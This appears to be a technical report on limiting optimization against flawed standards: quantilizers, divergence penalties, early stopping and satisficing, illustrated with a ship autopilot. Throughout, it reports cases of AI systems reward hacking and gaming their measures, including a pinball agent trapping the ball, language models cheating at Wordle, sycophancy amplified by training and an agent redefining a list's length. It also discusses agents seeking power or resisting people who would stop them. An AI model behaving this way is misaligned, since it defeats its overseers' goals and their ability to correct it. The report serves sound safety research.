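| 100,000 | 0.014 | 0.17 | 0.83 |

Better evidence about the score justifies harder selection, and q comes from data instead of intuition. That may make it harder to argue for lowering q a little each quarter. The temptation remains, though, because a smaller q nearly always raises S and the damage to G shows up later.

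The weak point is the assumption that errors lie between 0 and 1. If a ferry can pass every check and still sink during a crossing, with a G of −1,000, the allowance becomes about a thousand times larger. The company would then have to check some 15 billion crossings to reduce the allowance to 0.01. Measuring average error works for ordinary shortcomings of a score, but accounting for rare disasters still requires a long incident record or some other argument.

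With a different measure of error, the best policy may not be a quantilizer. Suppose the company has a model that gives a probability distribution for each behaviour's true value, and the generalization bound limits the model's average log loss on those values. The policy with the best guarantee then sometimes excludes the highest-scoring behaviours as well as the low-scoring ones, because the estimates at the top are too uncertain. Similarly, when errors follow a power law, the best forecast of G falls again at extreme scores.

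Almost any way of restraining an optimizer, including a penalty on KL divergence, is optimal against some set of possible errors. The optimality of quantilization is therefore a weak argument for using it unless the errors it guards against resemble those of a real standard. Quantilization seems to suit a designer who knows roughly how often baseline practice causes harm but has no idea which behaviours are responsible.

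### Many choices in a row

The factor of 1/q applies to one draw. If a ship quantilizes separately at each of T steps, a particular sequence of actions can become (1/q)^T times as common as it is among crews. With ten decisions in a crossing and q = 0.5, that is 1,024 times. To keep the whole crossing within a factor of 33, the ship could discard only the worst 30 per cent of options at each step, which leaves little room for improvement. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

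The multiplication matters only when harm depends on a combination of choices. If each crossing endangers only the vessels in it and doesn't affect later crossings, the harms add up, and a fleet with q = 0.03 causes at most 33 times the crews' total harm over any number of crossings. But suppose two of the company's ships meet and collide only if both choose a manoeuvre from their top eighth. If each ship quantilizes separately with q = 1/8, collisions become 64 times as common. If one quantilizer ranks the pairs of manoeuvres and draws from the top eighth of pairs, collisions become at most eight times as common.

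The remedy is to quantilize over whole voyages, or over complete policies for handling a voyage. The ship can still choose one action at a time, as long as each draw is conditioned on the earlier ones so that the full sequence has the right distribution. Those probabilities are hard to calculate when traffic is unpredictable. A company also has far fewer recorded voyages than recorded helm orders, so its estimate of baseline harm would be less precise.

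### Common harms and rare skills

A quantilizer offers no protection against harms that are already common. If 5 per cent of crews cut across other ships' bows to save time, and the score rewards speed, a quantilizer with q = 0.05 may do the same on every crossing without breaking the bound. The method is useful only for harms much rarer than q.

The bound also doesn't guarantee any gain in G. If a standard is so poor that only harmful manoeuvres score well, copying the crews is better than quantilizing at any q. Where a good q exists, the developer can still set q too high and let in too many mediocre manoeuvres, or set it too low and keep only a few harmful ones.

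A quantilizer limits excellent behaviour in the same way as harmful behaviour. Suppose one crew in 10,000 knows a manoeuvre that is better than any other. A quantilizer with q = 0.03 would use it at most once in 300 crossings. To use it half the time, q would have to be 0.0002, which would allow 5,000 times the baseline harm. A quantilizer would never use a manoeuvre that no crew has made, even if better radar has since made it safe.

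### When copying or optimizing has the better guarantee

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines how much the guarantee depends on what the score leaves out. It defines a "robust reward problem", in which performance is the sum of an explicit reward and an unknown implicit one. In this report's terms, G = S + I, where I is everything people care about that the standard misses. The agent also has demonstrations from a teacher, which serve as the baseline practice. They are "k-adequate" if I averages at least −k over them. The teacher can therefore forget to mention something, as long as the teacher's own conduct mostly respects it.

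The best strategy in the worst case then depends on the range of I:

| Possible values of I | Strategy with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| At most c, with no lower limit | Quantilizing |
| At least −c, with no upper limit | Optimizing S or copying the demonstrations, whichever guarantee is higher |
| No limit in either direction | Copying the demonstrations |

In the first case a quantilizer's expected G is at least

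E_Q[S] − k/q − c·(1 − q)/q.

The term in c is needed because hidden benefits can offset hidden harms in the average. Suppose I is +1 for 90 per cent of crossings and −9 for the other 10 per cent. Its average is zero, so the crews look adequate. But if the bad crossings score highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses only those and loses 9 points on each. Taylor's original result covers the case where c is zero.

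When losses can't exceed c, optimizing guarantees at least the maximum score minus c, and copying the crews guarantees at least their average score minus k. Carey proves that no other strategy can guarantee more than either of these. If I has no limit in either direction, any departure from the demonstrations could be arbitrarily bad, because the agent might give up an enormous unseen benefit.

It is unclear which case applies to a safety code. Disasters at sea make large hidden losses plausible, which rules out the second case. But a master who breaks a rule to avoid an imminent collision gets a low S for a very valuable action, so c is not zero. A quantilizer would tend to discard those crossings. The guarantee is most convincing for routine work where nobody can do much better than the code requires.

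### Experiments with quantilizers

Carey tested the idea on three simulated tasks. He ranked human players' demonstrations by a flawed score, trained a network to imitate only the top fraction, and compared it with one that imitated all the demonstrations and with a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the score.

| Task | Demonstrations | Score | True aim | What the optimizer did | Quantilizers compared with plain imitation |
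|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car: a car in a valley | 901 | How far right the car is | Finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper: a one-legged robot | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Keep moving forward | Leaned over and fell | Much better at q = 0.01, otherwise little different |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Points in the game | Points without trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers | Somewhat worse |

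The quantilizers beat the optimizers on all three tasks, even where theory didn't guarantee it. The paper's abstract says that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks", but that is generous, since copying the players would have worked better than quantilizing on two of the three.

Quantilization did best on Hopper, although in theory it should have been most reliable on the pinball task, the only one with an upper limit on I. Carey points out that the quantilizers had only samples from the baseline and imitated the top fraction imperfectly. Small samples probably made the imitation worse, because the top 1 per cent of 380 pinball games is about four games. The pinball score showed no clear trend as q fell, which suggests that imitation errors swamped the effect of selection.

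In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) studied agents whose observed reward is wrong in some states, for example because of a faulty sensor. They proved that without any assumption about the errors, no agent can be sure of doing much better than the worst one. Their quantilizing agent explores until it has visited every state, then picks a random state from those with an observed reward of at least δ and stays there. It uses a reward threshold instead of the fraction of baseline behaviour that Taylor's quantilizer uses.

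Suppose that rewards run from 0 to 1, that at most a share p of states is corrupt, and that at least a share 1 − δ of states has a reward of δ or more. The chance of picking a corrupt state is then at most p/(1 − δ), so the expected true reward is at least

δ · [1 − p/(1 − δ)].

The best threshold is δ = 1 − √p, which gives a true reward of at least (1 − √p)². If 0.1 per cent of states are corrupt, the agent loses at most about 6 per cent of the maximum reward. In the same case, an agent that goes to the state with the highest observed reward could lose nearly all of it.

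Other kinds of randomness don't give the same protection. In one of their examples, a single action leads to a good state and all others lead to a corrupt state that looks slightly better. An agent that mostly follows the observed reward but adds some random actions spends nearly all its time in the corrupt state. An agent that picks at random between the two states has an even chance of choosing the good one. A quantilizer of Taylor's kind would also fail here if its baseline were a uniform choice of action, so the protection comes from what the designer counts as an option. For example, a quantilizer for a ship could behave very differently depending on whether its baseline came from a record of helm orders or a record of completed voyages.

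Everitt and colleagues ran 100 trials on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth nothing, and one, two or four goal tiles were worth 0.9. Average true rewards after a million steps were:

| Agent | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard learner (Q-learning) | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Learner with randomized actions (softmax) | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
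| Quantilizer, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

A random choice among the high-reward tiles should average 0.45 with one goal tile, 0.60 with two and 0.72 with four. The results with two and four goal tiles are close to these values. With one goal tile the results are lower than expected, and they differ between thresholds even though all three thresholds admit the same two tiles, so something else, perhaps incomplete exploration, must have affected those runs. The average also doesn't show the risk in a single run, where the quantilizer settles on one tile that may be the worthless one.

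Quantilization works well when good solutions greatly outnumber corrupt ones. Everitt and colleagues mention a boat-racing game in which a trained agent circled a lagoon hitting the same targets and never finished the race. Circling scored only about 20 per cent more than winning, so they expect that a quantilizer could accept a score about that much lower and choose among many ways of winning. They also describe a version for tasks in which an agent can't stay in one state, but they say it is unsuitable for practical use because it would have to estimate the value of every possible policy.

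### Evidence from language models

The language-model tests closest to quantilization use best-of-n sampling. This method satisfies the same bound as a quantilizer with q = 1/n, because it makes no answer more than n times as likely as in a single draw, as confirmed by the density in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024). It is slightly less efficient, since the best of 32 draws has an average rank of 0.970, while a random draw from the top thirty-second has 0.984. The bound holds for any rule that picks one of n draws, because a harmful answer can't be picked unless it is among them.

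Gao and colleagues' best-of-n results show how little the bound guarantees about average quality. The gold score rose and then fell as n grew, although every policy satisfied the bound. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains one way quality can fall. Best-of-n makes an undesirable kind of answer, such as flattering agreement with the user, more common if that kind is overrepresented among the highest-scoring answers. The paper found that the corresponding condition for training under a KL penalty held for a nontrivial share of benchmark prompts. Harm concentrated in the top fraction is the worst case for a quantilizer, so the bound may be close to the actual harm for such prompts.

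Some developers soften the selection by giving several high scorers a chance of being chosen, instead of always taking the highest. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tried this on models that control robots from camera images and written instructions, with 75 candidates for each choice. Without selection, the robots completed 43.8 per cent of tasks safely. Some softened settings raised this by 8 to 9 percentage points, but the softest tested lost most of the gain, much as a q close to 1 would.

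*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) keeps the selection rule but changes the score, subtracting a penalty when an answer looks atypical for the model. The method assumes that a reward model is accurate only on typical answers. If the penalty is large enough wherever the reward model is wrong, a hard search becomes safe again. This could keep more of the benefit than a quantilizer does, but unlike the 1/q bound, it depends on recognizing unusual answers.

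One practical objection to quantilizing a language model is the cost. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* points out that gaining log(1/q) bits through selection takes about 1/q samples. Five bits take 32 samples and ten bits take 1,024, so a developer might do better to spend the money on a larger model. The post also argues that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying model to the same extent that it is more powerful. A reader replied that quantilizers should be compared with other kinds of optimizer, and that quantilizing makes sense if the original distribution is safe and the task needs little filtering. The developer could also avoid repeated sampling by training a second model on the selected answers, but the bound would then hold only to the extent that the second model copied them accurately.

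The same reader worried more about the original distribution. When asked for the plan of a good and capable person, a model trained on internet text may produce the plan of someone who only thinks he is good. Recorded crossings by licensed crews are a narrower and probably safer baseline. The guarantee holds even if the hidden harm of an action has no upper limit, though another reader claimed otherwise. The proof requires only that the average harm in baseline practice be finite, but that average is hard to estimate when a single rare disaster accounts for most of it.

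### Is a quantilizer a maximizer with few bits?

Some critics regard a quantilizer as just a maximizer with a short output. A perfect maximizer limited to n bits of output can specify a plan by its position in a fixed list of randomly generated plans. One of roughly the first 2ⁿ plans will be in the top 2⁻ⁿ by score, and writing down its position takes about n bits. The maximizer therefore scores about as well as a quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ.

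A quantilizer can also match an AI limited to a short output if the baseline consists of randomly written computer programs, with short ones more likely. Any particular n-bit program then makes up about 2⁻ⁿ of the baseline, so a quantilizer with a slightly smaller q will find something equally good. Each system therefore scores as well as the other, apart from a fixed number of extra bits. On this view, anyone who doubts that a short output makes a powerful AI safe should also doubt that quantilizers are safe.

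But the argument compares scores, while the 1/q bound limits harm. The second half of the argument also replaces the crews with random programs. "Full thrust, hold course" is a very short program, so it would be fairly common among random programs. Hardly any crew would do it in heavy traffic, so a quantilizer based on crews would hardly ever do it either. The fixed number of extra bits matters too. Ten extra bits are negligible in a theorem about large n, but they would raise the limit from 33 times the baseline harm to about 34,000 times.

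The protection a limit on bits gives depends on what the bits can select. If five bits can only pick one of 32 manoeuvres freshly drawn from the crews' own behaviour, they cannot make any manoeuvre more than 32 times as common, so the quantilizer's bound applies. There is no bound if they can select an instruction that no crew would ever give.

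## Early stopping, divergence penalties and satisficing

A quantilizer samples from recorded behaviour, whereas most reinforcement learning changes a network gradually. Developers usually limit optimization in reinforcement learning by ending training early, penalizing the policy for moving away from the starting model, or giving no extra reward once the score is good enough. The protection each limit gives depends on what the developer knows about S and G in advance.

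### Why the true reward rises and then falls

Karwowski and colleagues explain the turning point geometrically. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. These frequencies serve as coordinates, so each policy is a point, and the possible policies together fill a solid with flat faces. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of its frequencies, so for each reward function there is one direction in which expected reward rises fastest.

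If the directions for S and G are less than 90 degrees apart, training that moves directly toward higher S also raises G. Eventually the policy reaches a face of the solid, because no action can happen less than 0% or more than 100% of the time. Training then moves along the face in a direction that still raises S but may lower G.

For example, let x be the share of crossings in which a ship turns early and y the share in which it makes a wide detour. The standard awards two points for the turn and one for the detour, but the detour really costs a point:

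S = 2x + y, G = 2x − y.

The two directions are 53 degrees apart. The ship starts by turning early half the time and never making detours.

| Point in training | Early turns | Wide detours | S | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| Early turns reach their limit | 100% | 25% | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| End | 100% | 100% | 3 | 1 |

This example has no noise, and the formulas for S and G hold everywhere. G falls because the ship has no way left to raise S that also raises G, much as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of shared resources. Each face the policy reaches also slows the rise in S per unit of distance travelled. The more slowly S rises, the further the path has turned from the direction of S, and the more easily G can fall. Karwowski and colleagues take this as the reason harder optimization is riskier.

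### When to stop

Under their stopping rule, the developer sets θ to the largest plausible angle between S and G. Training stops when progress on S has slowed so much that the next step would gain less S per unit of distance than sin θ times the steepest possible gain.

In the example, the steepest gain is √5 (about 2.24) points per unit of distance and sin 53° is 0.8, so the limit is their product, 1.79. Once only detours can increase S, it gains 1 point per unit, which is below the limit, so the rule stops training exactly at the peak of G. A developer who believed the angle was at most 25 degrees would have set the limit at 0.95 and trained to the end.

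The rule is pessimistic, because it stops as soon as any goal within θ could start to fall. Suppose detours were the more valuable of the two, with G = 0.4x + 2.2y. This goal is also 53 degrees from S, on the other side. It rises from 0.2 to 0.95 by the stopping point and would have reached 2.6 by the end, so stopping there loses more than two-thirds of the available gain.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on the same 30,400 small experiments, in 19.3 per cent of which they had found that true reward rose and then fell. The rule prevented the fall in every case. The average loss of true reward ranged from 10 per cent in randomly generated environments to 44 per cent in grids where the agent could slip off a cliff. In the random environments the median loss was only about 0.1 per cent, so most of the loss came from a minority of runs. Some runs ended with more true reward because they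 stopped early. But in four runs out of five the true reward never fell from its peak, so stopping early could only reduce it.

For a safety code, θ is hard to find because it depends on everything the ship could do, and a record of crossings covers only what crews have done. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from a slow but trustworthy evaluation, such as expert judgement. If the estimate is too low, the rule may permit as much damage as unlimited training. They also suggest collecting more information about the true reward when training reaches the stopping point. In the example, a company could stop, ask experienced captains whether detours are worthwhile, and resume training with a better score.

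### A signal from the policy's own probabilities

Mahmoud and colleagues, whose policies learned to exploit a lenient verifier, propose a stopping signal that requires neither an angle nor a second grader. They call it the self-internalization gap. At each checkpoint they show the policy the rubric, have it write ten answers to each of 300 prompts, and calculate how probable each answer is with and without the rubric in view:

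Δ = average of [log P(answer | prompt) − log P(answer | prompt, rubric)],

where each logarithm is an average per token. The gap is normally negative, since the policy wrote the answers with the rubric in view. It moves toward zero as training makes the policy's ordinary answers resemble the ones it would give if it could read the criteria.

Across the four main runs, the gap had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the score from the panel of stronger models. The gap peaked within 100 training steps of the panel score's peak in every run, but that is a wide margin because a run lasted only about 475 steps. The training verifier's score was not a useful signal, since it peaked at or near the end of every run.

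Mahmoud and colleagues also ruled out length as a simple explanation. Answers lengthened most in the runs with the weak verifier, the same runs in which the gap stopped closing.

Stopping at the gap's peak had a modest benefit. In medical runs with policies of three sizes, it left the panel's score at most 0.13 per cent below its best, while stopping at the peak of the training verifier's score left it between 0.45 and 1.81 per cent below. Each setting was run only once, so the variation between runs is unknown.

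A larger weakness is that the method treats the rubric as the goal. With the strong verifier, the gap kept closing until the end of training, even though judges who did not see the rubric preferred the untrained model's answers. A developer who relied on the gap would have seen no reason to stop training. The method also requires a policy that can take written instructions, such as a language model given a safety code, so it can't be used with a network that turns radar ranges into thrust.

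### Why a KL penalty can fail

A developer who doesn't want to choose a stopping point can penalize divergence throughout training. The usual objective is the earlier trade-off between score and KL divergence, with β, the penalty per nat, in place of 1/λ. Some developers adjust β during training to keep D near a target. A small β gives little protection. All of Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs used a KL penalty with β = 0.01, and the policies still exploited the weak verifier.

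*Catastrophic Goodhart* shows that a high price may not help either if the score has a heavy upper tail. Take a very high score t, and let a policy exceed it with probability c/t while otherwise behaving like the baseline. This adds at least about c to the average score. If the baseline exceeds t with probability p, the cost in KL divergence is roughly

(c/t) · log[c/(t·p)].

With a heavy tail, log(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence required shrinks toward zero as t rises. The policy can therefore reach any average score while barely diverging from the baseline.

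The earlier power-law example, in which an error exceeds x with probability (0.1/x)^2.5, gives an idea of the numbers. Each policy in this table adds about one point to average S:

| Errors the policy seeks | Share of crossings | KL divergence (nats) | How much more common than in baseline practice | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10 | 6% | 0.46 | 6,000 times | 360 |
| Above 100 | 0.6% | 0.067 | 190,000 times | 1,100 |
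| Above 1,000 | 0.06% | 0.009 | 6 million times | 3,600 |

Expected G stays at about 0.50 in every row because the error is independent of G. A KL penalty of any size favours the last policy, which is the most extreme. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 can make such errors at most ten times as common, so it rules out all three policies. The chi-squared divergence also rises from row to row. In general, if the score's standard deviation in baseline practice is finite, the gain in average score is at most √χ² times that standard deviation.

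The theorem proves that such policies exist, but training may not find them. *Catastrophic Goodhart* itself states that score and distance would more likely grow together. One of its tests was a search for text that a reward model with 7 billion parameters would score as highly as possible. Producing the highest-scoring result 1 per cent of the time would have required a distance of over 13 nats and raised the average score by less than 0.03. A standard with an open-ended count, such as the number of hazard reports, could be much easier to exploit, because inflating the count takes no search.

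If errors are thin-tailed and independent of G, and G has no upper limit, the penalty works as intended, and expected G rises without limit as the developer lowers the penalty's weight. But Gao and colleagues' language models got worse under optimization, even though the reward models tested in *Catastrophic Goodhart* appeared thin-tailed. The paper attributes this to a dependence between error and quality, perhaps because the features that fooled the proxy also made the answers worse. A developer therefore has to check both the tail and the dependence, and neither is easy to see in ordinary behaviour.

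### Penalizing the situations a policy reaches

Laidlaw and colleagues use their preferred measure, the chi-squared divergence over situations and actions, as a penalty. Their simulation of insulin dosing shows why the situations matter. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step looks much like the baseline policy if only doses are compared, but over time it takes the patient's blood glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can guarantee an improvement in true reward. Comparing situations adds nothing for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but it matters for a ship or for a language model that works through many steps.

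Their own guarantee depends on r, the correlation between S and G in baseline practice:

ΔG/σ_G ≥ (1/r) · [ΔS/σ_S − √((1 − r²)·χ²)].

ΔG and ΔS are the gains over the baseline, and σ_G and σ_S are the baseline standard deviations. Suppose that r is 0.9 and S is spread evenly from 0 to 1. A company that keeps the top half of crossings, for which χ² is 1, is guaranteed a gain in G of at least 0.48 standard deviations. Keeping the top tenth guarantees 0.28, and keeping the top twentieth guarantees nothing. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* gives a sharper bound, which raises the first two figures to 0.56 and 0.29. Both bounds apply only if the policy never does anything that the baseline never does.

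Rare disasters make the correlation r hard to measure. Suppose that G also runs from 0 to 1 in ordinary crossings, but one crossing in a million passes every check and sinks a ferry, for a G of −1,000. Counting that crossing lowers r from 0.9 to about 0.25. At that level, neither bound guarantees any gain, however gently the company selects. A sample of a thousand crossings would almost certainly still give an r of 0.9.

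The experiments covered five tasks. These are median true rewards over five runs, with the best penalty strength for each method:

| Task | Baseline policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on situations and actions | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
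| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Watering tomatoes in a small grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Every penalty prevented the collapse that occurred without one. On the pandemic and insulin tasks, penalizing divergence in actions did little more than return the policy to the baseline. Penalizing divergence in situations worked better on those tasks, and the choice between actions and situations mattered more than the choice between KL and chi-squared. A KL penalty on situations alone did best on the pandemic task, at −10.24, but the pandemic policies still recovered only a small part of what training on the true reward achieved.

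These results make the method look better than it would in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best penalty strength by looking at the true reward. A shipping company would not have the true reward. It would also have to estimate how unusual each situation is, usually with a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell the policy's behaviour from the baseline's. *Robust Optimization* found that the original training schedule left the discriminator undertrained, and that the policy still visited situations the baseline never reached. Training the discriminator more reduced these visits.

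The same paper proposes training the policy for the worst goal that has a correlation of r with S. This improved worst-case results, and the paper's method chooses r without using the true reward. But r remains uncertain, and the definition of the worst case depends on it. The worst-case figures also exclude the runs that matter most for extremal Goodhart, which are those that entered a situation the baseline had not encountered, because the theory sets no limit on the harm there.

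### Stopping at good enough

Satisficing, a term that Herbert Simon introduced to economics in the 1950s, means accepting an option that reaches a set level instead of looking for the best. It suits pass-or-fail standards because the clause supplies the level. Once a ship meets the standard, a stranger manoeuvre earns no extra reward. The developer doesn't have to estimate an angle, tail or correlation, but does need a good reason to think that passing is enough.

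A satisficing level defines a set of acceptable options but doesn't determine which one to choose. Bendor, Kumar and Siegel remark in *Satisficing* that the idea still lacks a standard formalization. In their model, satisficing leads to optimal long-run behaviour in one class of problems and sensible but suboptimal behaviour in the rest.

Suppose that 900 of a company's 1,000 recorded crossings pass the standard, and that one of the 900 was dangerous. An autopilot that copies a random passing crossing repeats the dangerous one once in 900 times. An autopilot that copies the passing crossing with the lowest fuel use may repeat it every time. A third autopilot picks at random from all passing combinations of rudder and thrust, including many that no crew has tried, so its risk is unknown. All three satisfy the standard, and a system that maximizes S usually would too.

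A satisficer's threshold can also be set too high. *Catastrophic Goodhart* notes that the theorems on keeping only options above a threshold could describe a satisficer that picks at random among acceptable actions. With power-law errors, setting a threshold that very few options reach would therefore lose most of the gain in G.

SatisfIA, a research project on AI agents that don't maximize, tries to develop satisficing into a full agent design. *[Aspiration-based designs] 1. Informal introduction* describes agents whose goals take the form of constraints, which the project calls aspirations. Goals of this form could suit a code with many clauses. Heitzig, jossoliver and colleagues (2024), in *[Aspiration-based designs] Outlook*, sketch an extension to several measures at once, such as how many apples to buy and how much to spend at most. The agent aims for a region of acceptable combinations,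 so nobody has to convert apples into money.

A designer would have to word such aspirations carefully. A ship that turns 40 degrees in half its encounters and holds its course in the rest exactly meets an aspiration of a 20-degree average turn. An aspiration for the share of encounters that meet the standard would exclude that policy.

Critics object that maximization is not the main danger. An agent that wants a fixed but very large number of paperclips may still come into conflict with people who would stop it, and even a modest target leaves it a reason to resist them. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, has argued that satisficers and quantilizers can also tend to seek power because, roughly, for many goals, more of the successful plans involve keeping options open and gaining resources than giving them up.

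The project's researchers accept that conflicting goals are a separate problem and don't claim that aspirations are enough for safety. They also agree that unsafe plans may be too common for a random choice among passing plans to avoid them. But they reply that Turner's argument seems to assume a random choice, whereas they would choose by explicit safety criteria, such as how much control a plan gives the agent. This is better than choosing at random if the criteria are sound. However, a criterion that ranks the passing plans is another measure, and an agent that always takes the top-ranked plan optimizes that measure as hard as it can.

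The table compares these limits with a quantilizer, assuming the developer has what the second column lists. "Open" means the limit gives no dependable protection.

| Limit | What the developer needs | Regressional | Extremal | Causal | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping by angle | Largest angle between S and G | Prevents a fall in G | Prevents a fall if the angle covers untried behaviour | Prevents a fall if the angle covers manipulation of S | Open if the agent can change how S works |
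| Stopping by self-internalization gap | A policy that can read the criteria | Detected when verifier errors halted progress | Open where the criteria are incomplete | Open where the criteria are incomplete | Untested |
| KL penalty | Tail of the error and its relation to G | Works if errors are thin-tailed and independent | Open for rare, extreme behaviour | Open for rare manipulation with a huge payoff | Open for rare, deliberate exploits |
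| Quantilizer | Sample of baseline practice and its rate of harm | Raises average overstatement at most 1/q times | Excludes behaviour that no crew has shown | Limits manipulation that is rare among crews | Limits exploits that are rare among crews |
| Chi-squared penalty on situations | Correlation of S and G, disasters included | Can guarantee a gain in G | Charges heavily for unfamiliar situations | Charges heavily for manipulation that is rare among crews | Open if the discriminator misses the exploit |
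| Satisficing | A safe level and a rule for choosing | Helps if the level is modest | Open if untried behaviour can pass | Open, since manipulation can also pass | Open, since one successful exploit is enough |

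## Whether a weak optimizer can safely be rewarded against a standard

All these limits aim to keep an optimizer weak. The case for trusting a weak optimizer is that it stays close to people who already work safely. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. In baseline practice, compliance with the standard goes with little harm.
2. The trained system stays within a known distance of baseline practice.
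3. Harm grows no faster than that distance allows.
4. So the system's harm stays tolerable.

The argument works if the company can put numbers on the premises, but those numbers are hard to know. The company did this when it set a quantilizer's q from a million clean crossings and let no behaviour become more than 33 times as common.

### Whether compliant crews are as safe as they look

An accident record makes compliant crews look safer than they are if investigators look harder at rule-breakers. Suppose crews have 90 accidents on 900,000 compliant crossings and 100 accidents on 100,000 crossings where they break a rule. Accidents are ten times rarer on compliant crossings. If investigators record every accident that follows a breach but only a third of those on compliant crossings, accidents will look thirty times rarer on compliant crossings.

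Harm that takes years to appear causes a similar error. Suppose hard turns slowly weaken hulls, and the damage appears five years later on average, with exponentially distributed delays. If traffic is steady, a ten-year record contains 57 per cent of the damage its crossings will eventually cause, and a two-year record only 18 per cent. For a company with a million clean crossings over two years, this delay raises the smallest q it can justify for a limit of one in 10,000 from 0.03 to 0.17.

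Crews also do useful things that the text never mentions. Suppose another ship fails to notice a correct, early turn once in 100 encounters. The crew then warns the other ship by radio, which the crossing rule does not require, and this prevents an accident 99 times out of 100, so these crews have one accident in 10,000 encounters. An autopilot that turns exactly as they do but never uses the radio has one in 100. If the company compares only courses and speeds, the autopilot's KL divergence from the crews is zero.

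Maier and colleagues point out that human preferences leave many edge cases implicit. People who draft standards leave out what every competent crew already does, but a machine may not do those things.

A weaker form of the premise can still hold, in which compliant crews may do some harm as long as the company can put an upper limit on it. Collisions between large ships are hard to hide, and the company can allow for missing reports and wait for slow damage to appear. It can also compare everything that happens on the bridge, not just the ship's track. A trial with an experienced master aboard would not reveal that the crew lacked a habit, because the master would supply it himself.

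### Selection outside the training run

A company can stay within its limit in every training run and still end up far from baseline practice. Suppose it draws four behaviours from its crews' record, keeps the highest-scoring one, and repeats this until it has enough winners to train a network that reproduces them exactly. It then repeats the process with draws from the newest network, for ten rounds in total. A second-round winner is the best of four first-round winners, which makes it equivalent to the best of 16 original draws. A tenth-round winner is equivalent to the best of 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576.

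| Rounds | Equivalent to the best of | Sum of the distances measured in each round (nats) | Actual distance from the crews (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 16 | 1.27 | 1.84 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 3.18 | 5.93 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 6.36 | 12.86 |

Each round moves the network only 0.64 nats from the previous one, but the total distance from the original network is about twice the sum of these steps. Each round also quadruples the limit on how much more common a behaviour can become. If the original network makes the highest-scoring manoeuvre on one crossing in a million, the fleet will make it on about one in 1,000 after five rounds and on 65 per cent after ten. A company that can justify a factor of 33 should stop after two rounds, because a third would raise the limit to 64.

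Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, observed this compounding in language models. They trained a 410-million-parameter policy for four rounds, with a new proxy reward model each round, and used a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judgment. When each round continued from the previous policy, divergence from the original model accumulated, and the policies overoptimized again in the second round and did not recover. Restarting from the original model each round was more reliable but limited what further optimization could gain.

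Choosing among finished networks is harmless if each one respects the limit, because the chosen network then respects it too. Choosing is dangerous when the limit holds only on average over runs, as with a quantilizer that draws one complete policy and installs it. A developer who makes eight such draws and keeps the highest scorer can make a harmful policy up to eight times as likely as it would be with a single draw. Trying eight sets of reward weights and keeping the best result can have the same effect.

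Many copies of one policy can also repeat a rare failure. Suppose one crew policy in 10,000 is dangerous and q is 0.03. If each of 2,000 ships draws its own policy, the company can expect up to seven dangerous ships. If all the ships share one drawn policy, the expected number is the same, but the chance that the entire fleet is dangerous is up to 1 in 300.

Tools give an optimizer options that earlier measurements could not cover. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, improves computer programs by having a language model rewrite them and keeping the versions that score well. A user quoted in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) described how AlphaEvolve created a new type of list and redefined the list's length. An autopilot that can write its own code could similarly change what a verifier measures, and no crew's record would include an example of this.

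A system with memory can move further from the standard after training. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had language models play ten games of Wordle in a row, in which they could cheat by finding the hidden solution. When a model cheated, it often started only after several games, but then almost always cheated again. A short test would have missed both the rare first discovery and the repeated cheating that followed.

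The best way to address these problems is to measure each new system against the recorded crews rather than against its predecessor, and to count every candidate that anyone compared, including discarded runs. The company would also have to repeat the measurements whenever it adds a tool or lets the system keep a memory. The known distance is then a property of the whole development process, so the company can't establish it from a report on the final training run alone.

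### Which distances limit harm

Even an accurate distance may say little about harm, as the earlier comparison of KL and chi-squared divergence showed. For best-of-four sampling and a baseline rate of one disaster per million crossings, a company that knew only one of these figures could rule out only rates above the one shown:

| What the company knows | Highest disaster rate consistent with it |
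|---|---|
| No behaviour is more than 4 times as common | 1 in 250,000 |
| The chi-squared divergence is 1.29 | About 1 in 880 |
| The KL divergence is 0.64 nats | About 1 in 16 |

All three figures describe the same system. If r is the baseline rate of disaster, the highest rate p consistent with a chi-squared divergence of χ² is about r + √(r·χ²). For a KL divergence of D, it is the larger solution of

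p · log(p/r) + (1 − p) · log[(1 − p)/(1 − r)] = D.

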